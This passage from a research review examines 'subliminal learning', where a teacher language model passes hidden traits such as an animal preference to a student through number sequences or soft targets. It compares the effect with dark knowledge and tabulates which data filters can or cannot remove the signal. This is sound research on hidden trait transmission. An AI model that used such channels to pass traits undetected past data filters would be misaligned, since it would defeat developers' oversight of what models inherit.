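Transfer without shared weights is therefore possible but usually tiny. Sharing only the weights from before pretraining also preserves little of the effect, so having the same finished model matters most. The differences were smaller in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for the other pairs. A few Pythia students gained far more than the median, up to 61 points when they shared neither weights nor data order with their teachers. But the strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also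 made the students worse at modeling language.

When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text the students had written themselves, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the comparison of weights and pretraining data, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But those targets contain a probability for "bear" at every position, just as every target for the digit student included one for 3.

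In a version of their experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. Transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear when teacher and student were the same model, while almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Shared weights therefore seem to matter most when the targets don't include the trait's name.

A student must also be able to respond to the signal. In the same kind of training, students taken 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost none of the preference from more fully trained teachers, but teachers from that stage could pass it on to more fully trained students.

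### The older effects and number sequences compared

| Effect | What the student receives | Does the target name what it learns? | Must the starting weights match? | Data used | Could a filter remove the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted classes | Soft targets for pictures of other classes | Yes, each target has an entry for the missing class | No | About 54,000 images | Not by deleting pictures, but probably by deleting the entry |
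| Noise transfer sets | Soft targets for static | Yes | No | 60,000 images for digits, while photographs need more varied inputs | Not by inspecting the images |
| Memorized labels | Soft targets for some of the memorized examples | Yes, but not for the held-out examples themselves | No for linear classifiers, untested for GPT-2 | For a linear classifier, at least one target per input dimension | Partly, by removing small probabilities |
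| Distilled datasets | Optimized images with labels | Yes | No, but known weights help greatly | 10 to 100 images in the early experiments | Noise-like images are easy to reject, realistic ones less so |
| Watermarks | Sampled text | Yes, the favored tokens appear in the text | No | 640,000 passages for a student that reproduces the mark | Not by reading, though rewriting can weaken it |
| Number sequences | Sampled numbers | No | Not strictly, but transfer is usually weak otherwise | 10,000 lists from the same model, or a million for a weak effect across families | Not by reading, though masking divergence tokens can |

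Only training on number sequences teaches the student something that isn't stated in its targets, which makes the data harder to filter. To detect a preference for cats in digits, a developer has to know how a particular model associates the two, and this requires access to the model or to its outputs under different prompts.

The amount of data needed for transfer depends heavily on whether the student receives probabilities or samples. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training students on full probabilities for a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as using 20,000 texts.

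### Dark knowledge under another name?

Several people have described subliminal learning as a form of dark knowledge. Simon Willison, summarizing the 2025 finding on his blog, wrote that a model's data could transmit "dark knowledge" to another model. IBM's news article *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* likened the digit result to earlier work on dark knowledge. Both are passing remarks. Zur and colleagues are more specific, calling the effect of unlikely tokens "closely related to statistical leakage" from soft labels. They thereby propose a mechanism that researchers can test by changing how the teacher samples.

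Other papers treat subliminal learning as part of distillation without equating it with dark knowledge. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a failure mode of distillation in which filtering the data for meaning may not control what the student inherits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites the 2015 work on dark knowledge, but argues that the connection between the teacher's preference and the numbers it generates is close to random, so teacher and student need the same weights.

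Li and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, saying that subliminal learning "fundamentally challenges" conventional distillation, which they say assumes that knowledge passes mainly through task-relevant supervision. That may describe what engineers usually do, but by 2020 students had already learned to recognize digits by training on noise. Brockers and colleagues distinguish subliminal learning from data-free distillation, where researchers optimize synthetic inputs to imitate the teacher's training data, because subliminal learning works with arbitrary noise. The 2020 experiments also used arbitrary noise, but they differ from subliminal learning because their students received probabilities for the ten digits.

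The best evidence that trait transfer involves an effect separate from ordinary dark knowledge is how specific it is to one model. Steering vectors help a model predict its own numbers, but Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Ordinary dark knowledge is much less specific to one model because it mostly reflects which classes look alike. A preference for cats that leads one model to produce too many 7s may not have the same effect in another.

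The distinction is less clear for ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but can also occur between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Answers to such prompts can contain associations that both models share, and a filter may miss them.

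Whether subliminal learning counts as dark knowledge depends on how broadly one defines the term. Dark knowledge usually means the information in the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers, and a list of random numbers has no wrong answers. A broader definition could cover everything a teacher's output distribution reveals about the teacher, including its preference for cats. But that definition would no longer help predict when transfer will fail. For example, it gives no reason to expect that a Llama student will learn so little from Qwen's numbers.

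Subliminal learning can also occur without pretraining, as in the digit networks, and without shared starting weights, as in some Pythia students that acquired preferences from their teachers. The information enters the teacher's outputs and the student's gradients in the same way as in older forms of distillation, but the student turns it into behavior differently. In most of the older experiments, the labels on the outputs determined what the information meant, while a student trained on numbers relies on connections already in its weights. The closest precedent for this is Wang and colleagues' distilled images of 2018, which looked like noise and worked well only from the starting weights they were optimized for.
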